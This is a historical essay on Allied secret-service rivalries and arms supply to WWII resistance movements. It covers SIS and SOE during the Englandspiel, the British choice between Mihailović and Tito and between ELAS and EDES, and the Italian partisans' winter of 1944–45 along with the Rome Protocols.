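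### What SIS knew about the Netherlands

SIS was still handling SOE's radio traffic when the Englandspiel became established, so the dates don't support blaming the deception on SOE's decision to run its own radios. Lauwers sent his first messages under German control on 12 March 1942, more than eleven weeks before SOE took over the traffic. By 9 May the Germans had captured at least nine SOE agents.

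There is no evidence that SIS recognised the messages as false. It did know that the Germans had caught one of its own Dutch operators, Van der Reyden, because it had understood what his missing security check meant. SOE's Dutch agents were using a cipher that came from SIS, so SOE would have benefited from a warning that the Germans might know the system. It is unclear whether SIS gave one, and this is hard to settle because its archives are closed.

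The evidence for 1943 is better. On 23 June SIS received the telegram reporting that eight of SOE's parachutists were under arrest. According to englandspiel.eu's *Secret services*, Menzies passed this on at the end of June to Colin Gubbins, who became head of SOE that September. The website gives no references and relies heavily on Leo Marks's memoir, but SOE did investigate the report, so someone must have passed it on. SIS seems to have given SOE a correct warning in about a week, but SOE failed to act on it.

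SIS had a poor security record of its own. The Germans had caught its agents in the Netherlands too. In August 1942 it flew two agents to a Soviet airbase so that the Russians could drop them in northern Norway. Coldspur writes that the Russians kept them for two months and then dropped them, badly equipped, in Finland. The men were captured and handed to the Germans, who shot them.

### The attempt to take over SOE

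SIS tried to use the Dutch disaster to absorb SOE, according to Lashmar and Staerck. The idea of a merger was older. History Commons describes a file on relations between the services that includes a report recommending a merger and letters about setting up a joint committee. It appears to be the same file that *Special Operations Executive (SOE) organisation*, from the National Archives, dates from July 1940 to November 1942.

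The same file contains SOE's complaint that SIS refused to cooperate. SOE blamed this refusal for several losses, including those of intelligence agents in Denmark. The complaint is one side's case against a rival and needs independent support. The evidence generally favours SOE because its papers are open and those of SIS are not. Mackenzie acknowledges that he wrote mainly from SOE's point of view and saw other departments' papers only when SOE had copies.

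SOE's stronger argument was that ministers had given it a different job. An intelligence service could work with a few people who kept apart and seldom transmitted. SOE had to arrange deliveries to hundreds of groups and get them to act on the same night, which required many more agents and far more radio traffic. Its agents also picked up intelligence, which SIS saw first under the 1940 agreement.

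Whether sabotage or intelligence deserved priority depended partly on the date. In 1941 a few explosions in a French port could do little to shorten the war, and SIS might lose an agent in the resulting searches who would have been useful for years. By the spring of 1944 the Allies were about to invade, and although they still needed intelligence, they also wanted saboteurs to cut railways. There would soon be less reason to avoid drawing German attention.

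During the crisis of late 1943, SOE had several other opponents. In September the Foreign Office and the military authorities in the Middle East had agreed to end its independence there. Bomber Command, about to begin its main campaign against Berlin, was competing with SOE for aircraft. The historian David Stafford, quoted by Lashmar and Staerck, believes that only Churchill's intervention saved SOE. It also helped that SOE's critics had no good replacement to offer. Neither the Foreign Office nor the War Office could have taken over its dealings with resistance groups without major changes, and by January 1944 the invasion was too close to attempt them.

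### Dansey's memorandum

On 27 January 1944 Churchill made drops to the maquis the highest priority among Bomber Command's secondary tasks. Twelve days later Claude Dansey, the assistant chief of SIS, wrote a memorandum about a gloomy conversation with Colonel Passy, the head of de Gaulle's secret service. Passy reportedly doubted that even 2,000 men anywhere in France would act together in a guerrilla offensive when the Allies invaded. SOE's rivals used his remarks in one of their strongest attempts to have its flights cut, arguing that the flights stirred up the Gestapo and so endangered every secret agent in France.

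Dansey was biased against SOE, and Coldspur describes him as undermining it whenever he could. Passy was in Algiers that month, but when a historian asked him in 1966 about the conversation, he did not dispute the opinions Dansey had attributed to him.

The estimate of 2,000 looks much too low if it meant willing men, since there were more maquisards than that on the Vercors plateau alone. Most of them had no weapons, so Passy's doubt was more reasonable if he meant men who could fight at once, but their lack of weapons would then be an odd reason to send fewer guns.

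The point about the Gestapo was more serious. An agent in Haute-Savoie reported that the Germans had burned as many as 500 farms there during three midwinter months of 1943–44. Anyone gathering intelligence in the area would have had good reason to want the maquis elsewhere. But most of this destruction came before the large drops began, and many of the men were in the hills to avoid forced labour in Germany. Cutting the flights would have left them there with fewer weapons, though it might have prevented some later German operations, such as the attack on Glières.

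The attempt to cut SOE's flights failed because Churchill had become enthusiastic about the maquis. He had long encouraged SOE to bring its disputes to him. In January 1941, Mackenzie records, he invited Hugh Dalton, then the minister in charge of SOE, to come to him if colleagues opposed one of its schemes.

### Bomber Command's objection

Bomber Command would have objected to SOE's demands for aircraft even if every SOE network had been secure. Its commander, Sir Arthur Harris, wanted to bomb Germany, and an aircraft carrying Sten guns to France was unavailable for bombing that night. Van der Mandele notes that the RAF regarded even the two squadrons that dropped agents as an unwelcome diversion, and that those squadrons lost a great many aircraft and crews.

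The RAF had particularly good reason to complain about its missions to the Netherlands. A War Cabinet note quoted by Lashmar and Staerck called the losses on them "abnormally high". The crews shot down had been delivering weapons to the Germans, and the number of aircraft lost equalled about half of the Halifaxes that SOE had for northern and north-western Europe late in 1943.

At the January 1944 meeting, Portal pointed out that two American squadrons would soon be helping SOE. Bombing Germany remained Bomber Command's main effort, so Harris still had far more influence over SOE's supplies than Dansey did. The number of SOE flights to France depended on Harris and the weather.

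### Working together

The two services could cooperate when they had a clear common task. In September 1944, as the Allies approached the Netherlands, SOE, SIS and their Dutch counterparts set up a committee in London that met daily, and the serious friction there ended. In Burma in 1945, SOE ran successful operations with people from SIS, and one SIS officer, Major Torry, took charge of part of a large SOE operation, according to *SOE in Burma*.

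Closer links between SOE and SIS also carried risks. George Hill, who headed SOE's mission in Moscow, also represented SIS in some of his work. Coldspur writes that Soviet intelligence won over his cipher clerk and gained access to SIS's codes. A full merger might have stopped the quarrels about radios and recruits, but one leak could then have damaged both services. If SIS had run the merged service, it would probably have sent fewer weapons to resistance movements to protect its intelligence agents.

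### What resisters could do about it

Most resisters knew nothing about these arguments. In 1941 a French group might wait months for a radio operator without knowing that SIS had limited the number SOE could send. In February 1944 a reception committee that heard no message on the BBC could not tell whether the cause was bad weather or a decision in London.

A few people influenced the outcome, as Brault and d'Astier did when they put the case for the maquis to Churchill, but neither could make the RAF release an aircraft. The Dutch also had officials in London, but during the Englandspiel much of what they heard about SOE's work in the Netherlands came from radios that the Germans controlled.

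## Yugoslavia and Greece: arms as a means of choosing between rival movements

In Yugoslavia and Greece, rival resistance movements fought each other as well as the occupiers, so the British had to decide which to arm. At first they tried to use supplies to make the rivals cooperate. When that failed, they cut off one movement in each country and continued to supply the other.

### Two movements in Yugoslavia

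Germany and its allies conquered Yugoslavia in April 1941 and divided it up. King Peter and his government fled, eventually to London. Draža Mihailović, a colonel in the royal army, retreated to the hills with followers known as Chetniks, who were mostly Serbs and wanted to restore the monarchy. The rival Partisans had communist leaders and recruited from all the country's peoples. Josip Broz, the head of the illegal Communist Party, commanded them under the name Tito. By that autumn the two movements were fighting each other.

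According to Murray's *Order from Chaos when Chaos is the Order* (2016), Mihailović wanted to lie low and prepare for an Allied landing, partly because he feared German reprisals against civilians. This was close to what SOE had asked for. Ehrman (1956), in the official *History of the Second World War*, quotes an August 1941 statement by Hugh Dalton, SOE's minister. Dalton wanted the guerrillas to harass the occupiers but avoid any large rising until Britain gave the signal, whereas the Partisans did not wait for one.

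Britain backed Mihailović publicly, and the exiled government made him its minister of war in January 1942, but he got very little help. Ritchie, in *Air Power and Special Operations*, counts only 25 supply flights to Yugoslavia between February 1942 and January 1943. Until the Allies had airfields in Italy, only large bombers could carry a useful load that far, and the RAF wanted them for attacking Germany and hunting submarines. Ehrman's figures show how late the bulk of the supplies came:

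| Period | Tons by air | Tons by sea |
|---|---:|---:|
| June 1941–June 1943 | about 23 to the Chetniks and 6½ to the Partisans | no figure |
| July–September 1943 | 144 to both movements | no figure |
| October–December 1943 | 125 | 2,050 |
| January–March 1944 | 230–320 | 6,400 |
| April–June 1944 | 2,600–3,100 | 5,600 |

In April 1943 SOE estimated that Mihailović had about 100,000 troops. If that was right, British deliveries over two years came to about half a pound per man. That summer the Foreign Office told the American ambassador that roughly 10 tons a month had been arriving. This may have been true of the previous few months, but over two years it would have come to 240 tons, or about five pounds per man.

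Ritchie argues that the Partisans received very little before April 1944, by which time they were already much the stronger movement. Little had come by air, but ships had brought about 8,450 tons of supplies by then. Most of that cargo went to islands off the coast, and in late 1943 the Germans recaptured much of the coast and nearly all the islands. Little of the cargo reached units inland. Tito's largest force, the Partisans in Croatia, could hope for one aircraft load a week in good weather, and in November and December 1943 they received nothing by air.

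### From Mihailović to Tito

By early 1943 the British knew that some of Mihailović's commanders were taking weapons from the Italians to fight the Partisans. On 20 March the chiefs of staff decided to contact Tito. At the end of the month the British warned Mihailović that he would lose their support unless he stopped fighting the Partisans and accepted strategic direction from Middle East Command. He also had to stop collaborating with the Italians and with Milan Nedić, who ran the puppet government in Serbia. After long negotiations he accepted these terms in July.

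Captain William Deakin of SOE parachuted in to join Tito at the end of May, and in June Churchill and his colleagues decided to supply both movements. The American ambassador, John Winant, reported this to Washington on 30 June in a telegram headed *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Winant) to the Secretary of State*. Mihailović was to use British arms only against the Axis, and the British expected their 11 liaison officers in the country to find out if he broke this condition.

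When Italy surrendered in September, the Partisans disarmed at least six Italian divisions. The Chetniks captured much less. By the end of October Brigadier Fitzroy Maclean, who led a new mission to Tito, put the Partisans' strength at about 220,000. On 7 November he delivered a report recommending that Britain support only the Partisans. Ritchie writes that Mihailović received no more supplies after mid-November.

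Early in December the British asked Mihailović to destroy two viaducts on the main railway south of Belgrade, but he failed to do so. Ehrman presents the request as Mihailović's last chance. Cripps (2001), in *Mihailović or Tito?*, points out that Churchill had already told Stalin and Roosevelt at the Tehran conference that he was abandoning Mihailović, and argues that the request was meant to justify that decision publicly. The dates support Cripps's interpretation, although in December the British were still considering whether to support the Chetniks under another leader. They had withdrawn their last officers from the Chetniks by the end of May 1944, and King Peter, under British pressure, dropped Mihailović from his government.

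### Why Churchill changed sides

Murray divides historians of the decision into an orthodox school, which defends it, and a revisionist school, which attacks it. The two schools also disagree about what caused it.

Maclean's report is the traditional explanation for Britain's decision to back the Partisans. Churchill cited Maclean and Deakin when he defended the new policy in the House of Commons in February 1944, and the publisher's description of Deakin's memoir, *The Embattled Mountain* (1971), also stresses the Chetnik collaboration that their missions reported. But military intelligence was recommending strong support for the Partisans by the end of September 1943, when Maclean had been in the country for less than two weeks. The chiefs of staff had decided in March to contact Tito, before SOE's first missions to the Partisans arrived in April and May.

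The missions probably did more to persuade the Foreign Office and SOE's London headquarters. Both had favoured Mihailović, and neither had much access to the decoded German messages that Cripps thinks convinced Churchill. Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, was reading the radio messages of the German army and the Abwehr in Yugoslavia. Early in 1943 these described a German offensive against the Partisans and showed that the Italians were driving Chetniks to the battle in lorries.

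After a second offensive, the German commander, General Löhr, reported that his troops had killed 7,489 Partisans and lost 583 men. He also reported that 17 Chetniks had died and nearly 4,000 were prisoners. Churchill received the report on 22 June, the day he met his advisers to discuss arming the Partisans.

Löhr's figures probably made the Chetniks look more passive than they were, because his orders were to disarm them and put them in camps, whereas the Germans were trying to annihilate the Partisans. In March 1943 Tito's Partisans observed a ceasefire with the Germans while the two sides discussed exchanging prisoners and possibly acting together against the Chetniks. Hitler ended the talks. British codebreakers learned that a German agent was negotiating with the Partisans, but could not tell what about.

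If Churchill had known, he might have judged the Chetniks' bargains less harshly, but he would still have had strong evidence against them. Their dealings with the Italians went on for much longer. In the autumn of 1943 one of Mihailović's main commanders also signed a treaty with the Germans for joint action against the Partisans, and Churchill received the full text.

The deciphered messages cannot explain why Britain switched its support from Mihailović to the Partisans in 1943 and not earlier. In February 1942 an Abwehr officer in Sarajevo had already reported that in future the Germans would have to reckon only with the communists. Yet in June General Francis Davidson, the director of military intelligence, assured Churchill that Britain was right to back Mihailović, and dismissed the Partisans as "extreme elements and brigands".

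By 1943 the Allies were preparing to invade Sicily and then Italy, and they wanted to keep German divisions busy in the Balkans. Ritchie points out that the Partisans were active in Croatia and Slovenia, close to Italy and Austria, while Mihailović's strength lay mainly in Serbia and Montenegro. With few aircraft available, it made sense to supply the movement that was nearer the fighting and more willing to join it. Military expediency therefore seems the best explanation for the timing, since it gave the British a reason to want active guerrillas, and they could tell from the German messages which groups were active.

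Some writers instead blame the change in policy on James Klugmann, a communist and Soviet agent who joined SOE's Yugoslav section in Cairo in 1942 and lobbied his colleagues on Tito's behalf. SOE's Cairo office did press for contact with the Partisans, and Churchill asked it for a report when he visited Cairo in January 1943. But the chiefs of staff saw that report and did not change the policy until March, after military intelligence had sent them its complete file on the German offensive.

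Klugmann could slant briefings in Cairo, but he had no control over General Löhr's casualty reports. The supply figures also show little sign of his influence, since by June 1943 the Chetniks had received more than three times as much as the Partisans. Cripps could not examine everything Churchill knew, because nobody recorded the spoken briefings Churchill received and SIS has not released its written assessments. Klugmann may have helped Tito's case slightly, but the available documents are enough to explain the decision to back Tito without him.

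### Greece: one agreement for all the bands

The largest resistance movement in Greece was EAM, the National Liberation Front, which the Greek Communist Party controlled. EAM's army was ELAS. The main rival force, EDES, began as a republican movement, but its commander, General Napoleon Zervas, declared his support for the exiled king in March 1943. Zervas was strong only in Epirus, his native region in the north-west. At the end of 1943 ELAS had perhaps 20,000 fighters and EDES about 5,000. A smaller group, EKKA, also had a few armed men.

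SOE sent a party under Colonel Eddie Myers in October 1942 to cut the railway that carried German supplies south to the port of Piraeus. The party succeeded and stayed on as a permanent mission. Myers found Zervas the more reliable partner but needed ELAS for large operations, so the British supplied both with weapons and gold sovereigns.

In June 1943 the mission organised Operation Animals, a series of attacks on Greek communications intended to make the Germans expect a landing in Greece instead of Sicily. *The culmination of the conflict among the resistance groups*, on a Greek history website, describes the operation as very important to the success of the Sicily landing. The operation also deceived EAM, which Ehrman thinks became more willing to accept British terms because it expected an Allied army to arrive.

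The result was the National Bands Agreement of July 1943, whose text appears in the Hellenic Information Service's *Information Bulletin (A)* (1943). Each movement kept its own name, organisation and commanders. A joint headquarters, including a delegate from Allied headquarters in the Middle East, would order military operations. Bands were to stay out of each other's areas except in an emergency, by agreement or on orders from the joint headquarters. They also promised to help each other against the occupiers, to give prisoners a fair trial and to stop denouncing each other's politics.

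Under the tenth clause, the joint headquarters would distribute everything the Allies sent, and any area that broke the agreement would get nothing. The penalty was awkward because two movements might share an area, and the innocent one would suffer too. EAM and ELAS held three of the six seats at the joint headquarters, so the headquarters was unlikely to vote to punish them. The real threat was that the British could stop sending aircraft.

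The archive description of the mission's *Correspondence, Jul 1943, between Middle East Command and the British Military Mission* lists concerns about how the Greeks might use their arms after the war. According to Ehrman, neither the guerrillas nor the British had any illusions about the agreement. Still, it reduced the fighting between the bands for a few weeks and allowed Myers to bring six of their representatives to Cairo in August.

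The delegates asked that King George not return to Greece until the people had voted on the monarchy. The exiled Greek ministers at first seemed ready to agree but then united against the request, and the British sent the guerrillas home in September. The Waikato Times' *Rebuff to Greeks* (1943) reported that correspondents in Cairo couldn't tell whether most Greeks shared the delegates' views. The agreement had given EAM weapons and a share in military decisions, but it had not settled who would govern Greece.

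### The embargo on ELAS

After Italy surrendered in September, ELAS disarmed Italian troops and kept their equipment, although the British mission tried to take charge of it. EAM expected the Allies to arrive soon and meant to seize power when they did. In early October it took British attacks on Aegean islands as a sign that the invasion was beginning. On 8 October ELAS attacked EDES in strength.

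The British immediately stopped all supplies to ELAS and did what they could to support Zervas. Churchill and the BBC denounced EAM. ELAS went on fighting for about two months, and in mid-December both sides asked the Allies to mediate. Before anyone could arrange a truce, Zervas launched a surprise attack to recover lost ground. The two sides signed an armistice in early February 1944.

It is hard to tell how much the embargo contributed to this result. Ehrman says ELAS paused because the Germans had not withdrawn and Zervas was still resisting with British arms and equipment. The weapons Britain sent to EDES therefore probably had more effect than those it withheld from ELAS. The embargo may have made it harder for ELAS to replace ammunition, but ELAS still had its Italian weapons and remained much the larger force. EKKA gained little protection from any of this and collapsed that spring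 after the murder of its leader.

### When withholding arms gave Britain control

ELAS could defy the British because it had other weapons, but even a movement with no other source of arms did not necessarily obey them. EDES depended on British supplies more than any of the other three large movements did, yet its leader, Zervas, attacked without British approval while mediation was under way. The British could not easily punish him, because cutting off his supplies as well as those of ELAS would have left ELAS with no serious opponent.

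Mihailović's commanders could get weapons and transport from the Italians, so he was less dependent on Britain than he seemed. He also had little to lose by displeasing the British, who had sent him only enough stores to fill perhaps two dozen aircraft by the time he accepted their terms in July 1943. If his commanders had broken with the Italians, they could have lost more than Britain was giving them.

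In April 1943 SOE told the chiefs of staff that it lacked influence over Mihailović because it could not send him enough supplies. It thought his army could grow to 250,000 with enough arms and British staff officers. More supplies would have made a British threat to cut them off more serious, but they might also have made the civil war worse. British observers in Yugoslavia had warned that both sides would use the weapons largely against each other. That warning seems justified, since Mihailović had just mobilised his men for a major campaign against the Partisans.

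Divisions between the Allies also weakened the penalty. Roosevelt agreed in April 1944 to cancel an American intelligence mission to Mihailović, but it went anyway. Churchill found out in August and protested. By then Mihailović was using the Americans' presence to suggest that he still had Allied support. The Americans did not leave until November.

Tito received far more than the others and conceded little. In January 1944 Churchill began writing to him, hoping to protect King Peter's position. Tito replied that he would cooperate with the king if Britain and the king abandoned both Mihailović and the exiled government. He also wanted Peter to accept the laws of the Partisans' provisional government and the result of a postwar vote on the monarchy. The British then spent months persuading the king to meet the first of these demands.

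In return, Tito agreed to withhold comment on the king's new government for a time, and its prime minister prepared to meet him. The prospect of supplies probably encouraged this restraint. Georgi Dimitrov, the Bulgarian communist who passed on Moscow's instructions, had advised Tito to be flexible about the king so that Britain and America would find it easier to send material help. But Tito did not give up his claim to govern, and his provisional government had already forbidden King Peter to return during the war.

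Cutting off Tito's supplies would have damaged Britain's own war effort, and Tito presumably knew it. The Partisans were tying down German divisions that might otherwise have gone to Italy or France. In the winter of 1943–44 the Germans used 15 divisions against them. The British had much less to lose by cutting off Mihailović, who was doing little against the Germans, or ELAS, which was attacking EDES. So they used the threat of stopping supplies mainly against movements from which they no longer expected much.

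### Did the weapons decide who won?

The amounts that reached Yugoslavia strongly suggest that the Partisans depended on Allied supplies. By the end of June 1944 the country had received more than 17,000 tons by sea and air, about four times what aircraft had delivered to France by then. Some of this was food, clothing and medical stores, which a guerrilla army also needed. Between April and September aircraft also flew nearly 13,000 people out of Yugoslavia, many of them wounded, whom the Partisans would otherwise have had to carry or hide.

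Allied air support may have mattered just as much. When German airborne troops attacked Tito's headquarters on 25 May 1944 and scattered his staff, the Allies sent nearly 300 medium bombers and about 200 fighters over Yugoslavia, and the Germans soon lost control of the air. Tito also had Allied rescuers, unlike Mihailović. An Allied aircraft with a Russian crew flew Tito out in June, and he spent the next three months on the island of Vis under British protection.

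David Martin, a defender of Mihailović whom Ritchie quotes, puts the decisive moment earlier, arguing that Tito already had a monopoly of greatly increased Allied support by October 1943. The dates do not support this, because seaborne deliveries were only beginning that month and Mihailović was still officially receiving British aid.

The Partisans had also won their most important battle against the Chetniks before Britain sent them anything. In March 1943 Mihailović's forces failed to stop them from crossing the Neretva river. The Partisans then defeated the Chetniks around the town of Kalinovik, though the Italians had brought up Chetnik reinforcements and the Partisans had just fought their way out of a German encirclement. Many Montenegrin Chetniks reportedly changed sides afterwards. By the time Italy surrendered, the Partisans had perhaps 150,000 people. Ehrman describes them as short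 of arms and says that captured Italian equipment then made them a serious military force.

In Bosnia, Croatia and Montenegro, Allied supplies mostly strengthened a movement that was already winning. Their role in Serbia, Mihailović's home territory, is less clear. The Partisans attacked there in March 1944 but were retreating by mid-April, even though they were by then receiving substantial deliveries. The contest in Serbia was still open when Britain abandoned Mihailović. Allied arms and his loss of British recognition may have helped to settle it, but so did the arrival of the Soviet army that autumn, and their effects are difficult to separate.

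In Greece, British arms probably did change the balance, because without them ELAS might well have destroyed EDES in the winter of 1943–44. The arms kept EDES alive in one corner of the country but did not make it as strong as ELAS. The British never relied on an arms embargo to keep EAM from power. In September 1943, before ELAS and EDES began fighting, the head of the army, General Sir Alan Brooke, warned that Britain would need at least two divisions to carry out its policy in Greece if the Germans left. Churchill thought 5,000 men with armoured vehicles could keep order in Athens. British troops arrived in October 1944, and by December they were fighting ELAS in the streets of Athens.

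## Italy: Alexander's November 1944 proclamation and the partisans' winter

In northern Italy the anti-fascist parties, from liberals to communists, sat together on the Committee of National Liberation for Northern Italy (CLNAI), so the British did not have to choose between two resistance armies, as they had in Yugoslavia and Greece. The committee's armed force, the Corps of Volunteers of Liberty (CVL), fought both the Germans and the Italian Social Republic, Mussolini's German-backed state in the north. The communists' Garibaldi brigades were the most numerous units in the CVL.

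On 13 November 1944 General Harold Alexander, who commanded the Allied armies in Italy, told the partisans in a radio broadcast to stop large-scale operations for the winter. Many Italians took this as abandonment, and some have since argued that the British wanted to weaken the left before the war ended.

### Free valleys and missing aircraft

According to the Manawatu Times' *Alexander's Orders To Italian Patriots* (1944), Alexander asked the partisans in May, six months before the proclamation, to step up their attacks without coming too far into the open, because the time for a mass movement had not arrived.

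That summer, after the Germans had moved troops from the rear to the front, the partisans came into the open. They took over the Ossola valley near the Swiss border, the Carnia district in the north-east and several valleys in Piedmont, where local liberation committees acted as governments. Cacciatore (2019), in *Working with the enemy*, a thesis on British relations with the partisans, notes that General Raffaele Cadorna, the CVL's commander, was hesitant about these "republics". The partisans had to defend the territory they governed without artillery.

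They hoped they wouldn't have to do so for long. At the end of August the Allies attacked the Gothic Line, the German defences across the northern Apennines, and in September the US Fifth Army broke through at the Giogo Pass. In mid-October Colonel Roseberry of SOE was in Switzerland, asking Italian politicians whether the CLNAI could keep order in Lombardy, Piedmont and Liguria once the Germans had left. But by the end of the month the offensive had stalled short of the Po plain. Gotica Toscana's *The "Abominable Autumn"* blames the weather, planning errors and disagreements among the Allied commands.

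Supplies were also failing. Squadron Leader Beckett, a British liaison officer near Tolmezzo in the north-east, began asking for drops at the end of August and reported perfect flying weather in September. In mid-October he complained that British prestige had "now sunk below zero", and two days later he signalled that the partisans were "completely surrounded. Cheerio". Major Rudolf had men in the snow whose boot soles were tied on with string. Major Johnson repeatedly asked for ammunition but received containers that included woollen underpants.

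Captain Brietsche persuaded the partisans on Monte Grappa, in the Veneto, to hold their ground because he trusted that arms drops would come. The drops did not come in time, and the Germans surrounded the mountain, carried out mass executions and displayed the bodies of hanged partisans in the nearby town of Bassano. Weapons had also kept men in place at Glières, where there was a store of them.

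On 22 October No. 1 Special Force, SOE's organisation for Italy, collected these messages and sent them to its superiors. It warned that the enemy might soon overrun at least eleven missions in the north-east and asked for a forward airfield by 15 November. Without one, it might have to tell the army command that the available resources could not sustain the Italian resistance.

### The broadcast of 13 November

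Alexander's message went out two days before that deadline. *L'Italia dal 1943 al 1945*, a set of teaching slides from the Università di Teramo, quotes a long extract. In it, Alexander announced that the summer campaign was over and that the partisans now faced a new enemy, the winter. He told them to stop large-scale organised operations, save their ammunition and stores, and wait for new orders. They were to stay on the defensive but take good opportunities to attack Germans and Fascists, and to be ready for the next Allied advance. He did not tell them to disband or give up their weapons.

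Some partisans were already doing much of this. In mid-October several local leaders had stopped taking recruits because they could not arm, clothe or feed them. Their central command disapproved and said that unarmed men should take weapons from the Germans.

Even so, the message did not suit partisans who could not safely go home. Commander Holdsworth, a British special-operations officer, told Allied commanders ten days later that restraining partisans far from home did no good, and that the bands needed constant action to stay together and remain efficient. Cacciatore thinks Alexander had hardly consulted SOE, if at all.

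The Germans could also hear the message, and a history on the website MuseoTorino treats it as an unfortunate signal to them. They could reasonably conclude that no great Allied attack was coming before the spring, which left them freer to deal with the partisans. But they could see for themselves that the front had stopped moving, and the Allies had not hidden it. More than a week earlier, *Withdrawal Not Expected*, a press report on Papers Past, had described a general lull because of the weather.

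When an MP asked for Alexander's reasons, Sir James Grigg, the Secretary of State for War, replied that it would not be in the public interest to give them. He added only that a wish to abandon the partisans to the Germans was not among them (Hansard, *HC Deb 12 December 1944 vol 406 c1061W*, 1944). NS-Täter in Italien's *Autumn and Winter 1944/45* says the purpose was to prevent further losses. This fits the proclamation's wording and the supply position, since partisans who fought on through the winter would have used ammunition that the Allies could not replace.

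La Porta di Vetro (2022) writes that many partisans understood Alexander's message as disarmament or abandonment to their fate, perhaps a harsher meaning than he intended. On the night of 28 November the Allied command tried to reassure them by announcing over Radio London that aircraft would keep bringing them arms and food during the winter.

### How many partisans were left

Most of the estimates below come from the historian Santo Peli, as quoted in slides from the Università di Teramo. The slides give no source for the first estimate, and the figure for late November is one that CLNAI delegates gave to Allied commanders.

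| Date | Partisans in northern Italy |
|---|---:|
| January–June 1944 | rising from about 50,000 to about 100,000 |
| Late November 1944 | about 90,000 |
| After the autumn and winter sweeps | 20,000–30,000 |
| March 1945 | 80,000 |
| Eve of the April 1945 insurrection | 130,000 |
| Just after liberation | 250,000 |

The November figure may be too high, because the delegates were asking for money at the time. They also said there were about twice as many partisans in the cities, most of them unarmed. The low figure counts only those still under arms, and many of the others had gone home or into hiding. Even allowing for this, the movement probably lost well over half its fighting strength.

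The broadcast cannot explain all of this. Monte Grappa and the Ossola republic had already fallen, and recruiting had already halted. If the delegates' figure is even roughly right, most of the decline came after the broadcast, but so did the worst of the winter and a German and Fascist offensive across the Alps. MuseoTorino's claim that at least half of all German forces and the whole of Mussolini's took part looks exaggerated, since the Germans still had a front to hold. But their commander, Field Marshal Kesselring, wrote in his memoirs that fighting the bands had required his best troops, with artillery, tanks and flamethrowers.

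Mussolini's government also offered an amnesty. According to NS-Täter in Italien, it worked in some regions, where many fighters, facing a much stronger enemy and harsh living conditions, gave up at least for a time.

In February 1945 the 15th Army Group, the Allied army command in Italy, attributed the partisans' loss of strength to severe weather, poor food and living conditions, enemy operations and, last, Allied directives to reorganise for the winter. The Allies therefore accepted that their instructions had played a part, though they had an obvious reason to list them last. Alexander's broadcast probably did more harm to morale and trust in the Allies than to partisan numbers, since men without boots or ammunition would have had trouble staying in the mountains whatever he said.

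### The Rome Protocols

In mid-November four men from the north travelled to Allied-held Italy through Switzerland and France. They were Alfredo Pizzoni, the CLNAI's president; Ferruccio Parri, a leader of the left-wing Action Party; the communist Giancarlo Pajetta; and Edgardo Sogno, who worked closely with the British. The CLNAI had not chosen Sogno, but the Allies wanted him. Catalano's *La missione del C.L.N.A.I. al Sud* (1955) prints many of the mission's documents.

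On 23 November they met General Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, the Supreme Allied Commander in the Mediterranean. Wilson said he meant to help the partisans as much as possible through the winter, but that bad weather and the small number of aircraft limited what he could send. Pizzoni had heard that the Allies were considering 100 million lire a month, and said the CLNAI needed 160 million.

The delegates signed an agreement with Wilson on 7 December. It allowed the CLNAI and all other anti-fascist organisations up to 160 million lire a month between them, or about 1,800 lire for each of the 90,000 partisans the delegates claimed. Piedmont, where the movement was strongest, was to get 60 million, the Veneto 35, Lombardy 25, Liguria 20 and Emilia 10. These shares add up to 150 million, and the printed text does not explain the difference. The Allies could change the amounts as the military situation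 changed, and the total would fall as they liberated each province.

In return, the CLNAI accepted these terms:

- The CVL would carry out the instructions of the Allied commander in Italy, and its own military head had to be an officer acceptable to him.
- It would take particular care to protect factories and other economic resources from German demolition.
- When the Germans left, the CLNAI would keep order until an Allied military government arrived, and then hand over all its powers.
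- The partisans would then obey any Allied order, including an order to disband and surrender their weapons.

The agreement gave the CVL's command an official role, since it was now acting on Allied orders. The Ministero della Difesa's *Nonostante il lungo tempo trascorso* states that the partisans also got Cadorna confirmed as commander, with Parri and the communist Luigi Longo as his deputies. The delegates had asked for this in writing two days before the signing, but the text of 7 December does not name the three men. The delegates most wanted the CLNAI to be recognised as the Italian government's agent in the north, but the text does not do this either. They had to negotiate that recognition separately with the government in Rome, and they signed a second agreement with it on 26 December.

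The promise to disarm troubled them more than any other term. When they tried to replace the agreement, they argued that it might become public and that nothing would discourage the partisans more than the prospect of disbandment. They added that they had already promised to obey Allied orders, so a separate promise to disarm was unnecessary. The Allies insisted on keeping it, which Catalano attributes to fear of a repeat of the fighting in Greece.

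The delegates had little bargaining power, because the partisans needed money and boots at once and the Allies had little use for them before the spring. Tito, whom the Allies had needed more, had promised them much less. Parri later compared the signing to a British proconsul's treaty with some minor sultan. He wrote that the four men briefly considered refusing but decided that what they had gained was too important.

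### Recovery by April 1945

Allied aircraft dropped 5,907 tons of supplies to the Italian resistance during the war. In Europe, only France and Yugoslavia received more by air. Drops averaged about 300 tons a month over the twenty months between Italy's surrender and Germany's, but deliveries were very uneven. Early in 1945, when the 15th Army Group was generous with supplies, drops reached 951 tons, about a sixth of the wartime total.

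Allied Force Headquarters, Wilson's former command, thought this excessive and tried to reduce it. In February it had instructed the army group to avoid "indiscriminate expansion" of the partisan forces and to concentrate on stores other than weapons. Colonel John Riepe, who was in charge of the army group's special operations, objected, and the disagreement lasted until the end of the war.

Partisan numbers still recovered, and by the eve of the insurrection they were probably close to the previous summer's level. Supplies helped, but so did warmer weather and the approaching German defeat. Parachuted weapons contributed little to the final jump from 130,000 to 250,000. In February the army group had predicted a rush of recruits once it was no longer dangerous to be a partisan.

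The Allies held the partisans to their promise to disarm. In May Cadorna told them to hand in their weapons by 7 June, the deadline set by the Allied authorities. The Auckland Star's *Must Hand in Arms* (1945) reported that the partisans would receive certificates signed by Alexander and then join the police or the regular army.

### Did the Allies want to weaken the left?

Some Allied documents do support the charge of political hostility. In late December 1944 one branch of the Allied Commission, which supervised liberated Italy, opposed letting partisans keep their arms near the front because it feared a private army like ELAS. In January the Foreign Office worried about civil war in the north. The February instruction against expansion shows that headquarters wanted to limit the movement's size. Britain was also interfering openly in Italian politics. On 28 November, the day of the reassuring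 broadcast, its ambassador vetoed Count Carlo Sforza as prime minister.

But these documents all date from after the partisans' supplies had failed, and they mostly concern what armed men might do after liberation. The papers from the autumn suggest that the supplies failed because Wilson had given Yugoslavia absolute priority over Italy. Since this sent aircraft to Tito, who was himself a communist, the aim is unlikely to have been to hold back communism.

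Britain had some political reason to send the Italians more supplies. On 9 September the Foreign Office asked whether they could have more at the Yugoslavs' expense, for "political reasons", but the British minister at Allied headquarters replied that there were not enough aircraft. On 26 October Lord Selborne, SOE's minister, protested to Churchill about the small allocation for Italy and warned that cutting British supplies would increase the influence of OSS.

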